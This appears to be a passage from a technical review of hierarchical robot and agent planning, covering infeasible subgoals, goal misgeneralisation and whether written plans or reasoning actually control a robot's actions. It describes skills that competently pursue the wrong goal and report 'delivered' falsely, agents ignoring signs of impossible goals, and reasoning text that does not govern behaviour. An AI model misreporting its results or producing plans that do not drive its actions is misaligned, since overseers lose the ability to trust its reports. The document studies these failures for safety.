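Zhao and colleagues trained the agents for 1.5 million steps on 50 grids of 12 by 12 squares, then tested them on new grids, some with less lava and some with more. In the tests, the agents started far from the monster and had neither item. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals.

Skipper is a planner that links generated states into a graph and looks for the best path through it. With the evaluator, it made smaller feasibility errors on both kinds of unreachable target, chose such targets much less often, and succeeded more often on the new grids. LEAP also improved, but it failed so often on the full-size grid that Zhao and colleagues moved its sword-and-shield test to an 8-by-8 version. The evaluator also helped Dyna, an agent without subgoals that learns partly from imagined single steps. Dyna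 discarded an imagined step if the evaluator gave it less than a 5% chance of being possible.

In the sword-and-shield world, Skipper did best when its training mixture had more targets from other episodes, but it did best with more generated targets in a second world, where the agent starts with both items and only never-reachable targets can mislead it. A designer who doesn't know which kind of impossible subgoal will be common has to cover both, as the default mixture does.

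These experiments are careful, but the worlds had to be tiny because Zhao and colleagues checked the evaluator against exact feasibilities, which nobody can compute for a hospital. The method also needs a test of whether the agent has reached its target. In the grid world, this test compares two states directly, but in a world of continuous camera images someone has to design it. Zhao and colleagues built such a test for DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images, but lacked the computing power to produce results. An instruction such as "make the patient comfortable" is even harder to test because it doesn't specify a state.

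### When relabelling erases the failure

Hindsight relabelling causes another problem when designers apply it to the high level's own experience. Suppose the high level orders the robot to bed 21, a locked door stops it at bed 12, and the training program rewrites the order as "go to bed 12". The low level gains a useful example, but the high level's record now shows only a successful order to bed 12. Even if the original report was accurate, the training data hides the failure, so nothing discourages the high level from ordering the robot to bed 21 again.

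*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains the high level on both the failed subgoal and how far the agent got. If the low level misses its subgoal, the high level receives a return of zero for that subgoal and the training episode ends, so the agent loses all later reward. A separate entry records the last waypoint the agent reached and the reward earned up to that point.

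In tests on nine simulated tasks with five seeds each, the method outperformed seven earlier methods. The removal test covers only one environment, where a four-legged robot has to collect two keys before going to its goal. The full method learned to do this with three high-level decisions, while a variant with ordinary relabelling at the high level learned nothing.

Avoiding failed subgoals makes the agent timid, so Hwang and colleagues add a second policy that deliberately explores rarely visited areas. They also make the route planner treat unreliable areas as longer than they are:

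adjusted length = length × max(1, 5 × failure rate)

At the paper's best setting, a factor of 5, an area where 40% of episodes fail counts as twice its actual length, but a failure rate of 20% or less adds no penalty. That may suit a maze, but in a hospital, a corridor where one trip in ten ends in a collision would get no penalty.

### Reachable, but not reliably

A subgoal counts as feasible if the agent has any chance of reaching it, even one in a thousand, so planners need a finer measure. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, divide the agent's final distance from the subgoal by its initial distance. An agent that starts 10 metres away and ends 3 away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 of one that goes from 5 metres to 2. The method penalises both levels for high scores, so the high level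 learns to set easier subgoals while the low level learns to get closer to them. The measure takes little compute, but if it uses straight-line distance, a robot stuck behind a wall one metre from the bed still scores very well.

*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) penalises the high level for choosing subgoals with unpredictable results. A network learns the spread of states where the low level ends up after each subgoal, and the high level loses reward when that spread is wide. The paper compares this method with two earlier ones, HIRO and HRAC. HRAC restricts subgoals to states a few steps away. The table gives average success over five seeds, with standard errors.

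| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a gap and cross it | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% |
| Push a block out of the way | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Walk through a maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

The gain is large only in the first task, where a misplaced block can fall into the gap and make success impossible. In the second task, HRAC's average equals its standard error, as it would if one seed succeeded and four failed completely, so the comparison is weak evidence. The penalty made almost no difference in the maze, which has no movable block to misplace.

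In the second task, pushing the block from the wrong side makes the goal permanently unreachable. Early in training, many of the robot's predicted end positions lay in the area where this happens, but by the end they had gathered near the subgoal, away from that area. However, Srivastava and Jerath's penalty, like the surprise penalty in Safe Option-Critic, misses predictable failures, such as getting stuck at the same wall every time. They partly answer this worry by showing that the end positions moved towards the subgoals during training, but the penalty doesn't require this movement.

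### Pictures that a robot cannot reproduce

Robot planners built on video models generate images of the task in progress as subgoals for a controller to match. In *Dream What I Can*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) choose which frames of their training videos should serve as subgoals by giving each frame a reachability score. The score is the average of 0.95ᴰ, where D is again the number of steps needed, and a frame never reached scores zero. This combines speed with reliability, so a frame that the robot always reaches after 20 steps scores about the same (0.36) as one that it reaches half the time after six steps (0.37).

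The selection also rewards progress on the task and sensible spacing between frames. Gao and colleagues retrained the system with some of these terms removed and measured success on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated manipulation tasks:

| Terms used to choose subgoals | Success |
|---|---|
| Spacing | 81.8% |
| Spacing and reachability | 74.2% |
| Spacing and progress | 78.0% |
| Reachability and progress | 83.8% |
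| All three | 91.2% |

Adding reachability to spacing made the system worse, presumably because reaching the easiest frames often accomplishes little. Reachability helped only when combined with progress.

The same approach worked better than the alternatives on a real two-armed robot, with 20 attempts per task. It folded a cardboard box 8 times, compared with 2 for evenly spaced frames and none for a planner that generated the full video. It packed unfamiliar combinations of objects 13 times, compared with 4 for evenly spaced frames and 1 for the full-video planner. However, the reachability score only shapes the training data, and the trained planner can still produce an unreachable picture. *PILOT* (2026) describes a robot planner that relies on a second model to check whether subgoals are reachable. The second model predicts what candidate actions will do, but according to the paper,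 the generated subgoals can still be "unreachable or poorly timed".

### Language-model planners

Written plans fail in similar ways. According to *DUPLEX* (2026), language models that plan directly often produce plausible sequences that break unstated physical preconditions, leave out necessary steps or include actions the robot doesn't have. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a planner told to wash mixed laundry. Its plan is to collect the clothes, load the washer and start the cycle, which reads well but leaves out sorting. On that paper's benchmark of physical planning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43.04 overall. A much smaller model rose from 33.23 to 45.28 after training on the accompanying dataset, though some of that gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark's format.

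Changing the model seems to help more than changing the prompt or the arrangement of agents. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) places agents in worlds with exact rules, where attempting an action whose preconditions don't hold ends the episode as a safety violation. It found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures produce planning competence, and success varied more with the choice of model.

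One response is to train a separate scorer for proposed actions, which raises the same question about training data as Zhao and colleagues' evaluator. *CWM* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning works reasonably well when the wrong actions are obviously irrelevant, but does not directly train the scorer to rank a possible action above one that is plausible but impossible. The scorer needs examples of such plausible but impossible actions. A system can also pass each subgoal to a conventional motion planner, as in *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026). If the planner finds no workable movement, the system drops the remaining subgoals and gives the high-level language model details of why the subgoal failed, such as collisions.

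Software agents face impossible subgoals too, such as editing a file that doesn't exist. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave language-model agents unachievable goals and a way to report the problem or stop, but the agents often ignored signs that the goal was impossible. Newer models may do better. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) labels, at each step, whether a computer-use agent's current subgoal is still possible. The label is "no" if, say, a required file is missing or the application has a bug. The labels are based on the assumption that the agent will act appropriately from then on, so a subgoal that is possible in principle but beyond this agent still gets a "yes". Zhao and colleagues would call the same subgoal infeasible, because their definition depends on what the current sub-policy can reach.

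## Can a skill pursue the wrong goal under a correct plan?

The high-level policy can set a sensible, reachable subgoal and still not achieve it, because the skill is competently pursuing a different goal. Suppose engineers trained the hospital robot's "hand over" skill on a ward where the nurse always sat at the same desk. Taking the medicine to the nurse and taking it to the desk earned the same reward on every run, so the skill may have learned either. If it learned to go to the desk, then when the nurse is working at the far end of the ward, the robot will steer around a trolley, wait for a visitor to pass, set the medicine down on the empty desk and report "delivered".

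This is goal misgeneralisation, because the robot competently does the wrong thing. If a knock had turned its camera sideways, the robot might instead have circled by the door until its time ran out, which would have been a capability failure.

### Where the distinction comes from

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training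 levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin.

The unintended goal can also be something other than a place. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. This case is the closest to a hierarchy because fetching a key is a subtask, useful only if the agent needs the key to open a chest.

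Low reward alone does not make a failure goal misgeneralisation, since the behaviour also has to look goal-directed. If τ is what the policy did in the new situation, the formal definition requires that, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would behave this way, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is the probability that a fixed rule without a goal would produce the same behaviour, averaged over many possible rules.

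In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count it as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Neither definition requires the system to represent its goal internally.

Their clearest contrast comes from one agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and collected repeated penalties. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result worse.

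Another of their experiments is relevant to skills because they usually run for short periods. An agent earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. A skill trained only in short calls could have a similar defect that appears when a high level runs it for longer.

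Language models can also pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. When the next sum was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" even though there were no unknown values.

### What the high level would observe

A skill can pursue the wrong goal whether the plan is right or wrong. Suppose the patient is on ward A, so the right plan sends the robot there and a wrong plan sends it to ward B. The nurse is away from the desk on both wards. The table compares the report when the skill checks its own success with the report when a nurse has to scan a badge to complete the handover.

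| Plan | Skill's goal | Result | Report by the skill | Report with a badge scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right: find the nurse | The right nurse has the medicine | "Delivered" | Scan from ward A |
| Right | Wrong: go to the desk | The medicine is on an empty desk | "Delivered" | "Timed out" |
| Wrong | Right: find the nurse | A nurse on the wrong ward has the medicine | "Delivered" | Scan from ward B |
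| Wrong | Wrong: go to the desk | The medicine is on an empty desk on the wrong ward | "Delivered" | "Timed out" |

If the skill judges its own success, the high level receives the same report in all four cases. The badge scan makes the wrong skill goal visible as a failure, but the time-out doesn't reveal the cause, since a jammed wheel would also produce one. The scan also does little to expose a wrong plan, because a scan from ward B matches an order to deliver there even if the order was wrong.

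### A wrong goal or replayed movements?

A robot that leaves medicine on an empty desk might have no goal and just be replaying the movements that worked in training. Langosco and colleagues note that agents tend to memorise simple action sequences when their training environment isn't varied enough, so memorisation is a rival explanation to pursuing the wrong goal.

Moving the desk can show which explanation is right. A robot whose goal is the desk will find it in its new place, while one that replays old movements will lower the tray where the desk used to be. Moving only the nurse can't distinguish the two, because the tray would end up on the desk either way.

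The two problems also carry different risks. A robot with a wrong goal can get past new obstacles to reach it, and its run looks normal to the planner above it. A robot that replays movements tends to fail when the room changes, and a good report can at least show that failure. To correct these problems, the first robot needs practice with the nurse away from the desk, and the second needs practice in many different rooms.

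Very little of the evidence comes from explicitly hierarchical agents. The game agents were single policies. The main robot experiments test vision-language-action models, which are single networks that can serve as the action model beneath a planner. Testing such a network alone gives some idea of how a skill would respond to a correct instruction, but these tests include no real planner and no reports back to one.

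### What changes when the scene or the task changes

LIBERO, the widely used benchmark that includes LIBERO-Long, tests robots on the same tasks they trained on, with tiny changes in where objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes and tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, giving each 50 attempts per task. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell as low as 0.0%. The results for one task, putting a bowl on a plate, are typical in most respects.

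| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Objects look different | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Instruction reworded | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Different background | 100% | 96% | 4% |
| Objects in new positions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different task | 0% | 0% | 2% |

After the same background change, π0.5 scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on other tasks in the same group. Restyling objects and rewording instructions had little effect, but Zhou and colleagues argue that this stability mostly reflects memorisation, because the movements learned in training are still correct.

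Their position tests are better evidence that the robot was replaying learned movements than that it was pursuing a wrong goal. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when the researchers moved an object more than 0.2 simulator units. When they removed the target object, the robot made nearly the same movements as before, although a robot with any goal involving that object would have had reason to act differently.

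π0.5 is harder to classify. It averaged 38% on the group that includes the bowl task when objects moved, but the average covers very uneven results. On three tasks it succeeded in 88% to 98% of attempts, while on at least five others it never succeeded. In those three tasks it could evidently adapt its movements to a new layout. When asked for a different task, however, it succeeded in only 2% of attempts in each of the three. They are therefore the best candidates for a wrong goal in these results, since the robot has some competence that goes beyond replay and still doesn't do what the instruction asks.

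Two smaller tests show that the link between the instruction and the movements can be weak. Told to "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", the robot picked up a tin of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. It also put the dressing in the basket when the instruction was "xxx". Another model run succeeded at placing a bowl on a stove and turning the stove on separately, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

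These results don't show whether a robot given a new task pursued the old goal or replayed the old movements. A decisive test would change the task and the layout together, then check whether the robot completed the old task in the new layout. LIBERO-PRO lets researchers combine its other changes freely, but not with a change of task, to avoid meaningless combinations.

### Taking the instruction away

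If a robot succeeds without an instruction, it must be working out the task from the scene. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, ran LIBERO with blank instructions. π0 succeeded in 25% of episodes and π0.5 in 50%, compared with about 94% and 95% with normal instructions. Replacing every instruction with "Do something" gave a similar 26% and 47%. Shuffling the words left π0.5's success rate at 95% and lowered π0's by about five percentage points.

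These models do use the instruction, since blanking it hurt their performance. But if a bug deleted every instruction between the planner and the robot, π0.5 would still complete half of its tasks, and an engineer who looked only at individual successes would have trouble noticing the bug.

Testing robot policies with translated instructions can show when the scene reveals the task. In *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), Dong, Han and colleagues translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages and tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. On the Goal tasks, which share a scene but differ in what the robot should do, success fell from about 98% in English to between 6% and 17%. On the other three groups of tasks, it stayed between 49% and 98%.

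There are ten Goal tasks, so a robot that competently carried out one of them regardless of the instruction would be right about 10% of the time. The results are close to that, although a confused robot could have similar scores. Such failures are also hard to classify, because a robot that can't read Thai lacks a capability but may still move competently.

Zhan and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Shah and colleagues' test for capability. They left two Goal tasks out of π0.5's training, though the objects appeared in other tasks, and then tuned the model on a few demonstrations. Average success was 27% after 10 tuning steps, 31% after 100 and 91% after 1,000. Under Shah and colleagues' test, whether the model was already capable of the new tasks depends on how many tuning steps count as a small amount.

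They also tried to make the instruction matter more. Their method scores each action with the instruction and again without it, then amplifies the difference:

score = s(blank) + γ · [s(instruction) − s(blank)], with γ > 1

Amplification and training on many paraphrases together raised π0's average over nine instruction conditions from 52% to 82%, and π0.5's from 76% to 87%. But the nine conditions include blank instructions and "Do something", where a higher score isn't evidence that the robot obeys. By the formula, amplification should also change nothing when the instruction is blank, yet π0's success on blank instructions rose from 25% to 63% with amplification alone, so some other difference between the two systems must account for that increase.

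### A robot that reasons before it moves

A later model follows new instructions much better. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters. At each step, the model receives camera images, writes out its reasoning and chooses the gripper's next position, and a conventional controller carries out the move. This is at most a thin hierarchy, since the lower level only moves the arm to a given pose. The table compares the model with π0.5 under LIBERO-PRO's changes.

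| Change | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects look different | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

Tang and colleagues write that π0.5 "tends to carry out the task it was trained on in that scene". This behavior fits a wrong goal better than a general breakdown. But they took the model's LIBERO-PRO scores from Zhou and colleagues instead of running the test themselves, and a policy replaying memorized actions would also finish the old task in the old layout.

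The reasoning model's results are strong evidence that the new tasks are feasible and that ignoring the instruction isn't inevitable. They don't show whether reasoning explains the difference, because the two systems also differ in their base model and training method. The reasoning model is also less reliable when nothing has changed, and with a low reasoning setting its success on the standard test drops from 74% to 22%. Some of its failures would be easy for a high level to notice. On the standard test, 19% of its Goal episodes and 33% of its long tasks ended because it used up its text budget, which an interface could report much like a time-out.

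### Training against ambiguous goals

CoinRun suggests a remedy, which is to include training situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. The difficulty is that designers often don't know what the rivals are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use an adversary to find such situations automatically. Their method relies on regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a situation θ and the return of the current policy π:

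regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose a handover is worth 1 if the nurse gets the medicine and 0 otherwise, and the nurse is away from the desk in 1% of training runs. A robot that always goes to the desk averages 0.99, only 0.01 below a perfect robot. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average but never reaches the exact maximum, so it might well stop at this policy. If the robot then moves to a hospital where nurses are away from their desks 90% of the time, its average falls to 0.1.

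Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of training situations that separate the two goals, and let ε be the largest shortfall from the best average performance at which training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough.

Minimax regret training instead has an adversary choose the situations in which the robot has the most regret, and the robot learns to make that worst case as small as possible. Against the robot that always goes to the desk, the adversary chooses only runs with the nurse elsewhere, where the regret is 1, so training can't stop at that policy. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the situations open to the adversary. With ε = 0.01, the robot would average at least 0.99 in the new hospital.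 The bound loosens in proportion if the adversary is imperfect.

Experiments tested the idea in procedurally generated grid worlds, including a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes learned the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often. These results still fall short of the theorem's guarantee, because practical training doesn't always find the minimax policy.

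The set-up has one policy and no high level, so the results don't show how the method would work on skills inside a hierarchy. To apply it to "hand over", an engineer would need a simulator in which the adversary can move the nurse and the desk and vary where "cross the ward" leaves the robot. The skill would have to observe where the nurse is, and the reward would have to depend on the nurse receiving the medicine. If the reward depended only on the tray being on the desk, the robot that always goes to the desk would have no regret anywhere, so the adversary would not detect the failure.

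## Does the stated plan control the actions?

Suppose the hospital robot's planner writes "put the cup on the left side of the bedside table", and the robot puts the cup there. The action model may have ignored the written step and relied on its camera image, which showed that the left side was the only free spot. If so, the robot would have moved the same way if the planner had written "right side", or nothing at all. A nurse who reads the log will still assume that the written step produced the movement.

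Plan faithfulness is how much the stated plan determines the robot's actions and their outcome. It matters for safety because reading the plan is an easy way to supervise a robot. If faithfulness is low, the plan being checked has little effect on what the robot does, and correcting it won't fix the robot's behavior.

### Why training doesn't make the robot use its plan

The low level usually receives more than the plan. In the original design in *π0.5* (2025), one network writes a subtask such as "pick up pillow" and then generates movements from that text and the camera images. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses a separate planner, but its low level also gets the image, the state of the arm and the overall instruction. The robot needs the camera to adjust its grasp because a written step doesn't specify exactly where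 the pillow is.

These extra inputs allow the low level to do without the plan. Let a be the actions, o the camera image, ℓ the overall instruction and z the plan. If the plans in the training data always follow from the image and the instruction, then the plan adds no information about the actions:

p(a | o, ℓ, z) = p(a | o, ℓ)

A network that ignores the plan z can then fit the training data as well as one that relies on it. The two networks behave differently only when the plan conflicts with the rest of the input, which never happens in correctly labelled demonstrations.

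Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define faithfulness by whether changing a model's reasoning changes its action to match. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in a self-driving car's reasoning, the car must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original action by bypassing the reasoning. They distinguish this from functional reasoning, which only has to improve performance. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that robots trained on written reasoning could skip it at run time and keep the improved performance.

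### Erasing the plan

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a robot's low-level policy uses the plan it receives. For the experiment, they adapted π0.5 into a baseline with a separate planner and executor. The planner, a vision-language model, produces up to seven waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper command and a duration of 1 to 32 steps. The executor, a smaller network, turns each waypoint into movements and can also use the planner's internal representation of the images and the instruction. Because the baseline was built for this experiment, its results don't describe the original π0.5, which plans in words.

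The executor starts from random noise and refines it into a movement, so identical inputs produce slightly different movements. This variation gives a scale for the first measure, sensitivity:

S = median ‖π(q + δ; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖

Here π(q; ε) is the movement for target q and noise ε, with all other inputs fixed. The numerator is how much the movement changes when the target shifts by δ, and the denominator is how much it changes when only the noise is redrawn. At S = 100%, shifting the target by δ changes the movement about as much as redrawing the noise does.

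The second measure, utility, is the effect on success:

U = success with the intact plan − success with the erased plan

Xie and colleagues erased the plan by replacing every target with the arm's position at the start of that segment, so the plan no longer included any arm movement. They left the gripper commands and durations unchanged.

Erasing the target changed the executor's movements only 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise did. On LIBERO-Long, success stayed at 91.0% over 500 episodes, so U was zero. Other inputs had larger effects on the movements. Swapping the main camera image changed them by 281% of the noise baseline, swapping the instruction by 158%, and adding four steps to the duration by 19%. The plan's timing therefore had some effect, but its targets, which show a reader where the arm is supposed to go, had almost none.

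The low-level policy could therefore hide a broken planner. A planner that always output the command to stay still would have scored as well as a working one.

### A repair that made the robot ignore its camera

Xie and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the executor the target more directly. They fed the displacement q − s, from the arm's current position s to the target q, into every layer of the executor. Sensitivity rose to 348%, but success on LIBERO-Long fell to 15%.

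In the demonstrations, the displacement is roughly the sum of the movements that the executor is learning to produce. If the target is 10 cm to the right and ten steps away, moving 1 cm right at each step fits the demonstration well without using the camera. Xie and colleagues call this the "displacement-integrator shortcut". The shortcut fails when a target is slightly off, because the executor no longer uses the camera to correct its course. All of this version's failures were time-outs.

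The final method, normalised goal modulation, keeps the direct route but restricts it in three ways. The route is open only while the executor works out the rough movement, so the final adjustments depend on the other inputs. During training, random noise blurs the target so it gives only an approximate direction. In 15% of training cases, a blank replaces the target, so the executor has to learn to act without it. The noise and blanks also apply to the ordinary plan input, because the exact target would otherwise still reach the executor through it.

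| How the executor gets the target | Sensitivity to erasure (S) | Response to images, relative to baseline | Success on LIBERO-Long | Points lost by erasure (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input (baseline) | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 |
| Direct, unrestricted | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 |
| Final method | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 |

With the final method, erasing the plan lowers success from 96.2% to 88.8%, so the targets now contribute to the result. The unrestricted version has the highest sensitivity and utility in the table but fails 85% of the time, so high sensitivity is not evidence of a working plan. Interpreting sensitivity and utility also requires looking at success with the intact plan and the response to images.

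The same method raised average success over the four groups of LIBERO tasks from 95.85% to 98.45%. On a real two-armed robot, the planner succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts with the method and 46 without it, a difference too small to be conclusive. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once and tested the method on a single hierarchy. Erasure also tests only one unusual plan, an order to stay still. It doesn't show whether the robot would go to a different sensible target if the plan named one, which a person who wants to correct the robot needs to know.

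### Written reasoning

Robots that reason in words raise the same problem. DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, writes a few sentences about the scene and its next step before every ten movements. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced this text and ran the same 100 simulated episodes each time.

| Reasoning supplied | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
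| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Stated actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though an effect of up to about ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

Karnik and colleagues also compared what the model wrote about grasping and releasing with what the gripper did next. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in 76.1%. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because a robot that writes "grasp the pot" while still approaching it has no reason to close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are harder to excuse, and when the stated action was a release, the gripper closed more often (23.7% of cases) than it opened (8.7%).

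A second network then steered the text towards correct statements as the model wrote it. Correct claims about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but success over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. A supervisor would have had a more accurate account of the scene, but the robot was no more reliable. Steering still changed the outcome of individual episodes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so a net effect near zero can hide many changes that cancel out.

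*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect in the same model on the LIBERO Goal tasks, where only language identifies what to do. When the instruction named the wrong objects, supplying the correct reasoning recovered more than half of the lost success. The reasoning was then the only input that named the right goal, so ignoring it would have made the model less successful. In the task groups where the scene reveals more of the task, wrong reasoning did much less damage, and a test of 100 episodes could easily miss an effect that small. How much a plan controls a robot's actions can therefore depend on the tasks being tested.

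### Agreement is not control

Checking whether the plan agrees with the movements can mislead as a test of faithfulness. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement in driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. In one model, ORION, the text agreed with the driving at least 74% of the time in every scenario and at every distance. In another, Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the car braked early and the model kept writing that it should slow down when it was already crawling.

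Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that the driving model ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout another drive. This reduced the predicted distance travelled in three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order reduced it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, reduced it by 0.846 metres. ORION's text affects its driving, but the meaning of the text doesn't seem to be the reason.

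Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead left it 20.1 metres behind its normal run after 5.9 seconds, while text about accelerating made it plan to travel slightly farther. These effects are probably upper bounds, because the simulator looked unlike the model's training data, and weaker vision may have given the text more influence.

Foutter and colleagues give a general argument for the same conclusion. They prove that every faithful policy produces consistent reasoning, provided the consistency checks are perfect. But a policy with consistent reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, because it can write an explanation that fits its action without having used that explanation to choose the action. Consistency checks can therefore reveal that a plan is unfaithful, but passing them doesn't prove that it is faithful.

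Correcting a model's written reasoning is more useful when that reasoning controls its actions. When Karnik and colleagues applied their steering method to Alpamayo 1.5, correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 driving clips where the unaided model strayed furthest from the reference path, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 clips, the drop in collisions was small and not statistically significant.

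### Choosing actions that match the plan

The low level may also fail to carry out a correct plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 that alternates between writing a plan and acting on it. On familiar tasks, with the smallest of their three training sets, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese.

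Their method, SEAL, leaves the model unchanged and filters its actions. After the model writes a step, SEAL samples ten action sequences and runs each in its own copy of the simulator until the model would write its next step. GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, then uses images from the start and end to judge whether a sequence achieved the written step. The robot uses the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

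The table gives average success after training on the largest dataset, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Instruction reworded | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38% | 53% |

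After training on the smallest dataset, the success rate on new combinations was 18% without filtering and 16% with it. That is a drop of only two trials out of 100, which may be chance. It also illustrates a limit of filtering, which can't help if none of the ten sequences that the model proposes would work.

The method might work less well on a real robot than in the simulator. SEAL predicted outcomes with exact copies of the test environment. After GPT-4o approved a sequence, Wu and colleagues set all the copies to the state where that sequence ended. In effect, the robot got up to ten attempts at each step and kept one that appeared to work. A hospital robot can't undo a dropped vial, so it would need a learned model of the ward or a detailed digital copy, either of which could be wrong.

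The verifier also makes mistakes, particularly about whether the gripper is touching an object and in scenes where one object hides another. Suppose that 30% of the sampled sequences achieve the step, and that the verifier approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The share of approved sequences that are good is then

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

If the samples were independent, ten candidates would include a good one 97% of the time, and a perfect verifier would always pick it, so even a fairly accurate verifier loses much of the possible gain. Because GPT-4o receives only images from the start and the end, it could also approve a sequence that nearly hit a patient in between.

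Going from one candidate to ten raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. That average doesn't reflect the full wait, because each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds. The queries run in the background while other candidates are still in progress, but a real robot couldn't begin a step until at least one had finished.

### When the plan is wrong

SEAL rewards agreement with the written step, whether or not that step serves the task. Suppose the patient is on ward A, but the hospital robot's plan is to go to ward B. Without SEAL, some of its action sequences might still lead to ward A, because the low level also has the original request. With SEAL, the verifier would reject those sequences and approve the ones that reach ward B, so the robot would go to the wrong ward more often.

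A simple model shows when it helps to follow the plan more closely. Let c be the probability that the plan is right and f the probability that the robot follows it. If it doesn't follow the plan, it relies on the camera and the instruction and succeeds with probability b. Assuming that these chances are independent and that the robot always carries out a plan it follows,

success = f·c + (1 − f)·b

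so raising f helps only if c is greater than b. With b = 0.9 and plans that are right 98% of the time, raising f from 0.1 to 0.9 increases success from 91% to 97%. If the plans are right only 60% of the time, the same change lowers success from 87% to 63%.

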